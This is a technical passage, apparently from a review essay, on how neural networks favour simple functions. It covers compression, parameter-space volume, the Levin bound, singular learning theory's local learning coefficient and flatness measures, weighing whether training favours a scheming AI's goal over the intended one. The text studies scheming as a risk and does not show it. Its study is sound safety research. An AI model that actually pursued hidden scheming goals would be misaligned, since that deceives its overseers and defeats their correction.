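Compression also removes some kinds of content faster than others. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues trained some GPT-2 networks on number sequences generated by short formulas and others on random sequences. As they quantised the networks more coarsely, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the formula-generated ones. A network's goal might withstand compression as well as the formula-generated sequences did or as poorly as the random ones, and we can't tell which from the network's total size.

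A narrower approach measures only the change that fine-tuning makes to an existing model. Urdshals and colleagues cite work by Aghajanyan and colleagues in which adjusting 200 numbers in a network with 335 million parameters reached 90% of full performance on a fine-tuning task. This approach measures the description length of the new behaviour given the original network. But fine-tuning can change a model's tone and skills as well as its goals, and updates with similar performance can have very different description lengths. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) reports some fine-tuning updates that performed about equally well although their description lengths differed a thousandfold.

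## How much of parameter space a solution fills

Rounding a network's weights does little damage when many neighbouring settings of the weights work about equally well. We can use the volume of these settings as a measure of simplicity, so that a solution is simple if it fills a large share of parameter space, whatever its program looks like. Training starts from a random point in that space, so it should find large regions more easily than small ones.

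### Drawing a function at random

Fix an architecture and a distribution over its parameters, usually the one that supplies the starting point for training. The prior probability of a function f is

P(f) = the probability that the network computes f when its parameters are random.

This is the parameter-space volume of f. It counts every setting that produces f, by whatever mechanism.

A small example is a single unit with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose each weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability. The unit outputs 0 for every input exactly when all seven weights are negative, so the function "always 0" has prior probability 1/2⁷ = 1/128. A uniform choice among all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits would produce it with probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

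The function "always 1" has a prior probability of zero, because when all seven inputs are 0, the sum is 0 whatever the weights are, and the unit outputs 0. The function "always 0" fills 1/128 of parameter space, even though its program differs from the one for "always 1" by one character.

### The Levin bound

A theorem that goes back to Leonid Levin connects the prior probability of a function with its Kolmogorov complexity:

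P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c depends on the network and the distribution over its parameters but not on f.

The proof builds a program for f. Standard coding methods give a function with probability P(f) a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The program consists of a description of the network and the distribution, followed by the codeword for f. It reconstructs the code from the description and then looks up the function for that codeword. The construction treats the parameters as numbers of finite precision, so that there are finitely many settings to go through. If everything except the codeword takes c bits, then K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, which is the bound rearranged. A function that turns up once in a thousand draws therefore has a complexity of at most about c + 10 bits.

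Carlsmith suspects that this result is close to vacuous, because it applies to any distribution over parameters and so shows little about a particular one. If the description of the distribution isn't counted toward the code length, being probable is the same as having a short code, which is his trivial sense of "simple".

Two extreme cases support him. A learner that picks uniformly among the functions of seven bits has no bias, but it satisfies the bound because every function has probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and a complexity of at most 128 bits plus a constant. A network that ignores its parameters and always computes the same irregular table also satisfies the bound. That table has probability 1, but the network's description contains the table, which makes c large enough for the bound to hold.

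The constant is also a problem for ordinary networks. Even a compact program that sets up a ten-layer network with random weights takes a few hundred characters, or well over a thousand bits. A function of seven bits can always be described in little more than 128 bits, because its table of answers has 128 entries. Since the constant is so much larger than that, the bound allows any probability up to 1 for functions this small.

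Chris Mingard, who has done much of the experimental work on this question, replies mainly with empirical evidence. *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* cites experiments and a few theoretical results as evidence that the bound holds for neural networks, and reports that a single function can have a prior probability as high as 0.05. In a comment on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a post about his work, Mingard agrees that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here and explains that it comes in only through the Levin bound. Carlsmith finds the experiments with practical compression methods more substantive than the theorem.

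The bound is also only an upper limit on volume. It prevents complex functions from filling large regions but doesn't guarantee that simple functions fill them, as "always 1" shows. The function that adds BusyBeaver(9) to its input has a short program, but no network can compute it. Even a network that could represent only constant functions would satisfy the bound. Showing that networks favour short programs in general would require proving a lower bound that guarantees every function with a short program some minimum volume.

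### Turning the bias down

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed that large volumes for simple functions explain why networks with far more parameters than data do well on new examples. They tested this by drawing random parameters for a small network and recording which Boolean function it computed. The prior probabilities stayed below a curve of the form

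2^(−a·K̃(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and K̃(f) is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the function's list of outputs. For networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0, the choice of distribution over the parameters made little difference.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* points out that if nobody can change the bias towards simple functions, some other property of the networks could be responsible for their good performance. The study changed the bias by using tanh units, which squash their input through an S-shaped curve. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the network behaves chaotically. The researchers drew 100 million parameter settings for a ten-layer network with seven inputs, at each of several values of σ, the standard deviation of the weights. The bias was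 strong at σ = 1 and weaker at σ = 8.

The bias towards simple functions was still clearly present at σ = 8. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and random parameters nearly always produced a complex function.

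The reason is that complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability at that level is proportional to

2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.8, a function of complexity 100 is less probable than one of complexity 20, but all functions of complexity 100 together are about 65,000 times more probable than all those of complexity 20. *A brief note on simplicity bias* warns against confusing the claim that each simple function is more likely than each complex one with the claim that the outcome will probably be simple.

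At σ = 1, the measured probabilities were nearly the same at every level of complexity, as α = 1 predicts. This is relevant to Hubinger's shortcut of comparing only the simplest goal of each kind, which works if that goal holds most of the probability of its kind. When the number of functions grows with complexity as fast as the probability of each one falls, the simplest function holds only a small part of the total, and the number of more complex functions also matters. Nobody knows how the number of possible goals grows with their complexity.

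Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes the same pattern using Zipf's law, in which the function at rank R has a probability proportional to 1/R. The two descriptions agree because about 2^K functions are at least as simple as a function of complexity K, which puts that function near rank 2^K. If the probabilities followed Zipf's law exactly, the most common function of seven inputs would have a probability of about 1/89.

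The weaker bias made trained networks less accurate on new inputs. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the rest. On simple target functions, the σ = 8 network made many more mistakes. It usually learned a function more complex than the target, while the σ = 1 network usually learned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets. When the researchers discarded every result above a chosen level of complexity, the σ = 8 network did best with the limit exactly at the target's complexity and got worse as they raised it. The limit hardly helped the σ = 1 network. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse with larger initial weights, though the researchers could not calculate the probabilities for those networks in the same detail.

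These experiments measure complexity by Lempel-Ziv compression or another practical proxy. Mingard's thesis relates volume to a more interpretable measure in a network with discrete weights. Any Boolean function can be written as several AND conditions joined by OR, and the thesis proves that networks of this type correspond one-to-one with such expressions. A function's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its shortest expression.

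The preference also depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that networks with random weights are not inherently biased towards simplicity, and that the bias comes from components such as ReLU units, residual connections (which let a layer's input bypass it) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network). Transformers get their bias from such components. With other components, researchers can build networks biased towards any level of complexity.

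### Does gradient descent sample by volume?

Volume describes networks with random parameters, and developers don't find networks by drawing parameters at random. Suppose they did, and kept drawing until a network fitted the whole training set S. The probability of ending up with a function f that fits would be

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit. If two functions both fit, the ratio of their probabilities is simply the ratio of their volumes, so a schemer and a model with the intended goal would compete on volume alone.

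In 2021 Mingard and colleagues tested whether SGD behaves like this procedure by comparing the probability that SGD returns a given function with the probability that random sampling returns it. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the two probabilities agreed to first order for many datasets and architectures. *A brief note on simplicity bias* concludes that, to whatever extent trained networks find simple functions, they do so because of the architecture and its parameter space rather than the optimiser.

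As a further check, the researchers in the Boolean study took the five functions closest to the target at each level of complexity and calculated how likely such functions were to fit m random training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs fits 64 examples with a probability of 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. They then multiplied the probability of fitting the examples by the prior probability of the complexity level. The result predicted the complexity of SGD-trained networks well, for both strengths of bias and for several targets and training set sizes. Since the calculation leaves out gradient descent, its success suggests that the prior and the data largely determine the complexity of the trained networks in these small systems.

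The agreement probably weakens in the systems that the argument about scheming concerns. Mingard's thesis finds that SGD approximates random sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn features, meaning that their internal representations change substantially to suit the task. The Boolean study likewise suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias of random networks. Networks that learn modular addition also often memorise first and find the general rule much later, an order that continued sampling by volume gives no reason to expect.

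Even a small departure from choosing functions in proportion to their volume could affect which goals a network learns. When volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, SGD could match them to first order and still favour one function over another a thousand times more than their volumes predict. That factor is about 10 bits, the size of the smaller gap that Hubinger considered.

### The volume around one trained network

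Randomly sampling parameters can't measure how much of parameter space computes the same function as a large trained model. Even with 100 million samples, a function needs a probability of around 10⁻⁸ to be likely to appear once. Researchers therefore start from a trained network and estimate the volume of the region around it where the network behaves similarly.

Let w* be the trained parameters and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds that of w* by at most ε. A theorem from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes how this volume shrinks as the tolerance does. For smooth enough losses,

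V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε goes to 0.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The multiplicity m is a whole number, often 1, that contributes only a slowly varying factor.

If a network has two parameters between −1 and 1 and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is instead w₁², the second parameter has no effect, and the region is a strip from w₁ = −√ε to √ε. Its area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. A smaller λ means a larger region when ε is small.

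A region that fills a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the space takes b bits to specify, so specifying a setting to within tolerance ε takes λ · log₂(1/ε) bits, apart from constants.

| Loss near the minimum | Region with loss at most ε | λ | Bits at ε = 2⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of radius √ε | 1 | 8 |
| w₁² | Strip of half-width √ε | 1/2 | 4 |
| w₁⁴ | Strip of half-width ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 2 |

If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, then λ = d/2. Each parameter that has no effect lowers λ by 1/2, so in simple cases 2λ is the number of parameters in use. But λ can also fall while that number stays the same, as the last row of the table shows. Both w₁² and w₁⁴ depend on one parameter, but w₁⁴ is flatter near zero, so a wider range of w₁ keeps the loss close to zero.

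The LLC ignores constant factors. If the loss is 100w₁² instead of w₁², the strip is ten times narrower and takes 7.3 bits to specify at ε = 2⁻⁸ instead of 4, but λ is 1/2 in both cases. The difference stays at 3.3 bits however small the tolerance becomes, while the total number of bits grows without limit, so λ dominates in the end. As with the constant in the invariance theorem, this is little comfort to someone comparing two goals a few bits apart at a realistic tolerance. (The volume also depends on the coordinates used to write the network, which the next section takes up.)

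### From volume to code length

Urdshals and colleagues turned volume into a description length. In their two-part code, the sender and receiver share a network architecture and agree on a finite list of distributions that it can represent. Each distribution gets a codeword of length

log(total volume of parameter space / volume of settings that come within ε of the distribution).

The code is therefore short for functions that the architecture can express in many ways. A coarser list reduces the number of bits needed to send the model but increases the number needed to send the data. The best tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

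They prove that the redundancy of this code, its excess length over a code that uses the true distribution of the data, is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows.

To leading order, the model's description length is λ log n. The classical theory gives (d/2) log n, which counts every parameter, including those that have no effect. With a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so lowering λ by 1 shortens the description by about 20 bits. The theorem assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, and the bounded term could offset a difference of 20 bits.

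A less formal argument connects λ with rounding. Rounding d parameters to a grid of spacing h divides parameter space into cells of volume hᵈ. If a cell may be as large as the region of acceptable loss, the number of bits needed per parameter is about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A cell can have the right volume and still not fit. For the loss w₁² at ε = 2⁻⁸, the strip is 1/8 wide and 2 long, so its area is 1/4. A square cell with sides of 1/2 has the same area but is four times too wide. Urdshals and colleagues use the volume condition as a stand-in for the stricter requirement that the cell fit.

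Their experiment tests whether the connection holds anyway. They took checkpoints from the training of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, rounded the weights more and more coarsely, and recorded the smallest number of intervals per weight that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Calculating λ exactly is impossible for such models, so they estimated it with a noisy random walk that stays near the trained parameters and is biased toward low loss. The estimate is the average rise in loss during the walk, multiplied by a scale factor. A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance contributes 1/2 to the estimate, however steep the rise, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing.

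Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress. Over a large range of training steps, the critical number of intervals rose linearly with λ, and the linear fit accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98) for the models shown. Other compression methods, such as low-rank approximation, showed the same ordering less clearly.

The fit is impressive for networks of this size, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits. The theory predicts a straight line in the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, but over a narrow range a relationship that is linear in one can look linear in the other. Both quantities also rise during training along each curve, so anything else that grows during training could produce a correlation. Urdshals and colleagues add that the estimates of λ are sensitive to the settings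 of the random walk and probably differ from the true values.

### Simple without being short

The mathematician Daniel Murfet has argued that having a small λ is not the same as having a short program, using an example about unreliable computers.

Murfet considers a universal machine that reads a program from a tape and sometimes misreads a symbol. Each symbol has its own error probability, and these probabilities are the parameters. When they are all zero, the machine runs the program perfectly. The loss is the squared error in the output probabilities, and Murfet asks how fast it rises as w, the probability of misreading one particular symbol, increases.

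A symbol that the program never uses adds nothing to λ. To this extent, shorter programs have a smaller λ. If a single misreading of a symbol makes the output wrong, the probability of a wrong output is roughly proportional to w and the loss to w², which adds 1/2 to λ. But the machine may read the same symbol several times, and the program may be able to recover from one misreading. A wrong output then requires two misreadings, so its probability is proportional to w² and the loss to w⁴, and the symbol adds only 1/4. In general, if the program can recover from s misreadings of a symbol, that symbol adds 1/(2(s + 1)) to λ.

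A longer program can therefore have a smaller λ than a shorter one. If the losses from different symbols add up, a program of 100 unprotected symbols has λ = 50, while a program of 150 symbols that can each survive one misreading has λ = 37.5. The longer program then fills more of parameter space at small tolerances.

If the example extends to goals, volume might favour a goal that a network stores redundantly over one with a shorter description. A schemer's goal would need few bits to describe, but could be fragile if every bit mattered. Whether training rewards this kind of robustness is unknown. Murfet's example concerns idealised Bayesian learning, which weights parameter settings by their volume and their fit to the data. He mentions one possible sign of the same effect in real transformers, where some attention components take over when others fail.

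### The dispute over singular learning theory

Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, denies that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. Its theorems imply that with enough data, a Bayesian learner concentrates on regions with a small λ, but not that the functions in those regions are simple in any independent sense. Whether they are simple depends on the parameter-function map, and the general theorems hold for almost any such map.

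Skalse's counterexample is a machine that fits polynomials up to x⁴ with 15 parameters. Each coefficient is a product of parameters, with one factor for the constant term and five for x⁴. A product of five factors can stay at 1 while the factors change, so the parameters seem able to vary a great deal while the machine still computes x⁴. Skalse argues that x⁴ therefore has a lower λ than simpler functions that fit the data equally well. Murfet replied that the parameters can also vary for the simpler functions, because a product with one factor at zero stays at zero however the other factors change. He was not sure which had the lower λ. The volume law gives them all the same λ of 5/2, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whichever power the machine learns.

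Skalse's general point does not depend on that example, though, and Murfet accepted that some model of the kind must exist. One parameter is enough to build it. Let w lie between 0 and 1, and let the machine compute

f(x) = (1 − w³)x⁴ + w³.

Every value of w fits the single data point x = 1, f(x) = 1. At w = 0 the function is x⁴, and at w = 1 it is the constant 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output is within 0.001 of x⁴ whenever w is at most 0.1, but it is within 0.001 of the constant only when w is above about 0.9997. A random w is therefore 300 times more likely to give a function this close to x⁴ than one this close to the constant, although most people would call x⁴ the more complex function.

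Murfet's main answer was that the two sides mean different things by complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is an absolute measure, the number of bits needed to specify a machine, whereas the LLC is a relative one, the number of bits per example needed to refine an almost correct setting within a given model. He also thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that this missing explanation was exactly the criticism.

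By the end they disagreed about little except what to study next. Both expect a small λ to go with simplicity in real neural networks, but Skalse objects that this is an extra assumption that does not follow from the theory. Skalse would rather study the parameter-function map directly, and guesses that fully connected networks favour functions with small Boolean circuits. Another participant thought the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling mattered more than either of them allowed.

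Skalse's objection matters for predictions about goals because λ is a property of a particular network that pursues a goal, not of the goal itself. A different architecture could reverse how two goals rank by λ, much as a different programming language can reverse how they rank by description length.

### A bound that covers new kinds of input

The LLC is also limited because it only measures how the loss changes on data like the training data. A direction in parameter space that leaves this loss unchanged counts as free room, even if moving along it changes what the model does in unfamiliar situations. The region around a trained network could therefore include models with quite different goals.

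Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, measures volume in a way that avoids this. He considers a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over the parameters of a network and predicts yes-or-no labels one at a time. Pick any setting w of the parameters, and let V_ε(w) be the volume of all settings whose predictions match those of w to within ε on every possible input. Over n examples, measured in bits, the learner's total expected loss is at most

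the total expected loss of w + nε + log₂(total volume / V_ε(w)).

The last term is the number of bits needed to locate w in parameter space. If the matching settings fill 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the space and ε is 0.001 bits, then over a million examples the learner does worse than w by at most 2,000 bits, or 0.002 bits per example.

This bound does not require the examples to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution. It would still hold if a learner trained on photographs of animals outdoors and then saw photographs of animals indoors. The proof resembles the one for Solomonoff induction, with the volume of a solution in place of the weight of a program.

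The bound limits how much the learner loses in total but not when. If two goals predict the same labels throughout training, the learner can incur all the extra loss the bound allows the first few times their predictions differ. A bound of 1,000 bits allows many confident mistakes after deployment, and the learner recovers from them only if it keeps learning.

Bushnaq then asks whether a network and a universal machine with limited time and memory could simulate each other using a fixed number of extra bits, as two programming languages can. He thinks something like this holds in one direction, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate the network if it is given a description of the architecture, and the extra bits are the length of that description. The conjecture in the other direction is that a network can simulate the machine. If so, every program of length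 K that runs within the machine's limits would fill a volume of at least about 2^(−K − c), where c depends only on the machine and the architecture. The Levin result lacks a lower bound of this kind.

He thinks the second conjecture is false for arbitrary architectures, because his definition of a network covers anything with adjustable parameters, including a family of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate such a machine, such as transformers that write out a chain of thought, but he could not prove it for them. In a random network, the parameters that a short program leaves unused have random values, and it is hard to stop these from interfering with the computation. His attempts at a proof kept giving bounds in which the program's length is multiplied by some factor. With a factor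 of 3, for example, a 100-bit program would be guaranteed a volume of only about 2⁻³⁰⁰, ignoring the constant, instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

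## Flatness, and what changes when the same network is written differently

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move slightly, and sharp if it rises steeply. Since the 1990s, researchers have treated flat minima as simple because rough values of the weights are enough to describe them. But the usual measures of flatness depend on how the network is written, so the same function can correspond to a flat minimum or a sharp one.

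### Curvature and coarse weights

Suppose a network has a single weight, and moving it a small distance s from the minimum raises the loss by ½hs². The number h is the curvature, or second derivative. With several weights, the curvature depends on the direction of movement. The Hessian is a square table that holds this information, with a row and a column for every weight. Its entry for weights i and j says how fast the slope of the loss along weight i changes as weight j increases. Moving the weights away from a minimum by a small vector δ raises the loss by about

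½ δᵀHδ.

Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions along which the loss again rises by ½hs², with a separate curvature h for each direction. These curvatures are the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the largest is the curvature along the steepest direction. The sum of the eigenvalues is called the trace. Adding independent noise of standard deviation ρ to every weight raises the loss on average by about ½ρ² times the trace.

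In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argued from minimum description length that such a minimum corresponds to a simple network, because its weights can be specified less precisely. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1 and the loss may rise by 0.01. If the curvature is 2, the weight can be off by 0.1 in either direction, so 10 evenly spaced values are enough, and specifying one takes 3.3 bits. If the curvature is 200, the weight can be off by only 0.01, which requires 100 values and 6.6 bits. Each fourfold increase in curvature adds one bit.

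### One function at two curvatures

The small network from the first section computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x). Suppose its only training example has input 1 and target 1. While w₁ is positive, the loss is

(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly, and all these pairs compute the same function, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. At each pair, the Hessian has rows (2w₂², 2) and (2, 2w₁²) and eigenvalues 0 and 2(w₁² + w₂²). The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the loss stays the same.

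At (1, 1), the largest curvature of the loss is 4 and the squared norm of the weights is 2. At (10, 0.1), the curvature is about 200 and the squared norm is about 100. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.01 at the first setting and to 1 at the second.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this kind of rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to challenge the idea that flat minima do better on new data. They proved that, for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and for any chosen number, some rescaled setting computes the same function with a largest curvature above that number. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many directions sharp at once. The same method could make a schemer's network sharper than that of a model with the intended goal without changing the schemer's behavior.

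The 1997 definition has a different problem because it uses the size of the whole region, which can be infinite. In the example, the settings with loss below 0.01 form a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip gets thinner as w₁ grows, but it never ends. Its area is about 0.46 between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, and the same for each further tenfold increase in w₁, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the region also has infinite volume for every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network in which neither layer's weights are all zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this definition.

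Counting bits for both weights gives the same total at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though the largest curvature is 50 times as high at (10, 0.1). With a tolerance of 0.01, either weight at (1, 1) can be off by 0.1, while at (10, 0.1), w₁ can be off by 1 and w₂ by only 0.01. The first weight therefore needs 3.3 fewer bits and the second needs 3.3 more. But this balance depends on having one weight on each side. If a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, multiplying the incoming ones by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 removes 33 bits and adds 3.3. The network then seems about 30 bits simpler, though it still computes the same function. That difference is three times the smaller gap between goals that Hubinger considered. A code can prevent this by using more bits for large weights.

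### Different weights or different labels

Rescaling is a symmetry of the network because it changes the weights without changing the function they compute. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes the two basic symmetries of a network with one hidden layer: rescaling each unit separately and reordering the units. Reordering is harmless here because it changes neither the eigenvalues of the Hessian nor the weight norm.

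A change of coordinates, by contrast, keeps the network at the same setting but changes the numbers that label the setting, much as a temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) stress this difference in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*.

Suppose a network has one positive weight w and the loss

(w − 1)²(w − 3)².

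Suppose the loss of a network with one weight w has two minima, w = 1 and w = 3, which may compute different functions. Both have a curvature of 8. If we write the weight as u = ln w, the curvature at each minimum is multiplied by (dw/du)² = w², so the curvatures become 8 and 72. If we use u = w² instead, the factor is 1/(4w²), and they become 2 and about 0.22. The second minimum is nine times as sharp as the first when we use ln w, but only one-ninth as sharp when we use w².

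Engineers do change coordinates in practice. Weight normalisation, for example, describes a group of weights by its overall size and direction. For one trained network, Kristiadi and colleagues computed a standard approximate score for comparing models, which includes the Hessian. The score was −212.7 in the ordinary coordinates and −227.1 after weight normalisation, although the fit to the data was identical. Part of the difference comes from a redundant parameter that weight normalisation adds.

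Description length can avoid this problem. The length of the variational code for the weights, KL(β‖α), stays the same if we convert both distributions to the new coordinates. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the problem arose when researchers replaced this quantity with flatness, which depends on the coordinates.

The table compares six measures. "Rescaling" means moving to different weights that compute the same function, and "new coordinates" means relabelling the same weights.

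| Measure | Rescaling | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity of the function | Same, because the function is the same | Same, because the function is the same |
| Raw flatness (largest curvature) | Changes, from 4 to 200 in the example | Changes with the square of the local stretching |
| Weight norm | Changes, from 2 to 100 (squared) in the example | Changes if computed from the new numbers |
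| Smallest norm among equivalent weights | Same, because the minimum already covers every rescaled version | Changes if computed from the new numbers |
| Volume of a function under a fixed distribution | Same, because the volume already counts every rescaled version | Same if we convert the distribution too, but not if we give the new numbers a fresh uniform distribution |
| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | Same, because rescaling multiplies small volumes by a constant | Same if the conversion is smooth in both directions, because small volumes change by a bounded factor |

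The last row follows from the volume law in the previous section, which is c · ε^λ up to a slowly varying factor. Multiplying volumes by a constant changes c but not the exponent λ, which is the LLC. In the two-weight example, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Without the condition on the coordinates, λ can change. If w = u³, whose inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero, the loss w² becomes u⁶ and λ at zero falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

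The LLC does not depend on constant factors such as ordinary curvature, so curvature can affect only lower-order terms in the code that Urdshals and colleagues constructed.

### Repairing the measure

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, moves each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, a 1% increase in both weights changes (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01) and (10, 0.1) to (10.1, 0.101). The product is 1.0201 in both cases, so the loss rises equally. The worst-case version is

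max [ L(w + δ) − L(w) ] over all δ with ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division is separate for each weight. For small ρ, this behaves like a Hessian whose (i, j) entry has been multiplied by |wᵢwⱼ|. In the example, the largest eigenvalue of that adjusted Hessian is 4 at every minimum.

Transformers have symmetries that this correction does not account for. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that attention uses certain pairs of weight matrices, G and H, only through the product GHᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ leaves the product unchanged. Rescaling is the special case in which A is a multiple of the identity. In a single attention layer with four d × d matrices, these symmetries make 2d² of the 4d² parameters redundant.

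Their replacement, geodesic sharpness, treats all settings that these symmetries connect as a single point. It measures how much the loss can rise within a fixed distance of that point, along the shortest paths in the resulting curved space. These paths have no known formula for attention layers, so da Silva and colleagues approximate them.

For changes of coordinates, Kristiadi and colleagues recommend tracking the metric, the rule that assigns a distance to every small change in the parameters. In the example with u = ln w, a step of 0.01 in u near w = 3 changes w by about 0.03. If we still measure distance in w, a small step in u counts as three times its size, and dividing the new curvature of 72 by 3² gives the original 8. With many weights, the same correction replaces the Hessian H with G⁻¹H, where G is now the matrix that represents the metric.

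This makes flatness independent of the coordinates, but we still have to choose a metric. If we measure distance in ln w, the two minima have curvatures of 8 and 72 in every coordinate system, including the original one. Kristiadi and colleagues stress that any metric gives consistent answers when converted properly, which they see as freedom to choose a suitable one. But when we compare the simplicity of two solutions, the metric is one more arbitrary choice, like the reference machine for Kolmogorov complexity.

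Other repairs measure a different property of the curvature. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use a soft rank of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions with appreciable curvature. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly curvature is spread over directions. They divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, so rescaling a whole layer has no effect. But multiplying every curvature by 100 has no effect either, although a code would then need more bits for the weights. Their measure may predict performance well, but it no longer measures the precision that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had in mind. It is also guaranteed to stay the same only when whole layers are rescaled. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) had already warned that rescaling one unit at a time could still change earlier repaired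 measures.

### How well sharpness predicts performance

The practical case for flatness came from image classifiers. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches did worse on new images and had sharper minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights, also improves many image classifiers. Zhang, Sun and Liu found that it raised one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 72.6% to 74.9%.

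*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts the test error of more modern networks. The paper measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models. It is 1 if the sharper model always has the higher error, −1 if the sharper model always has the lower error, and about 0 if sharpness and error are unrelated.

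They first took 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation was close to zero or negative, depending on the version of the measure. They then took CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, and 71 fine-tuned versions of it. On unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, the sharper models consistently did better. The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For this group, τ never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the models' errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

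Some of these models had not reached a very low training loss, which might have obscured the effect, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness predicted test error well among convolutional networks trained with the same kinds of image distortion. But across all the convolutional networks, τ was only 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, τ was −0.68 for one version.

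Sharpness correlated more closely with the learning rate, the size of the training steps, than with performance. Larger steps led to flatter minima. When a network starts from random weights, large steps often help it generalise, so flatter networks tend to perform better. When a pretrained model is fine-tuned, large steps can damage useful features it has learned, so flatter models can do worse on unfamiliar data.

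Even in a very simple model, the best measure of sharpness depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a linear predictor in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) score 1 on both measures, while (½, ½, ½, ½) scores 2 on the average-case measure and ½ on the worst-case one. The first predictor is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, which is the better guide if only a few inputs matter. The second is flatter by the worst-case measure, which is the better guide if many inputs matter.

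Correcting for the symmetries of attention strengthens the correlations, but their sign still differs between CLIP and BERT. Da Silva and colleagues compared sharpness with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error, in groups of models from the same two collections. For CLIP, τ moved from −0.41 with adaptive sharpness to about −0.7 with geodesic sharpness, so sharper models tended to generalise better. For BERT, it rose from 0.06 to 0.28 or 0.38, depending on the metric, so flatter models tended to generalise better. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is of limited use for prediction until someone can explain why the sign varies.

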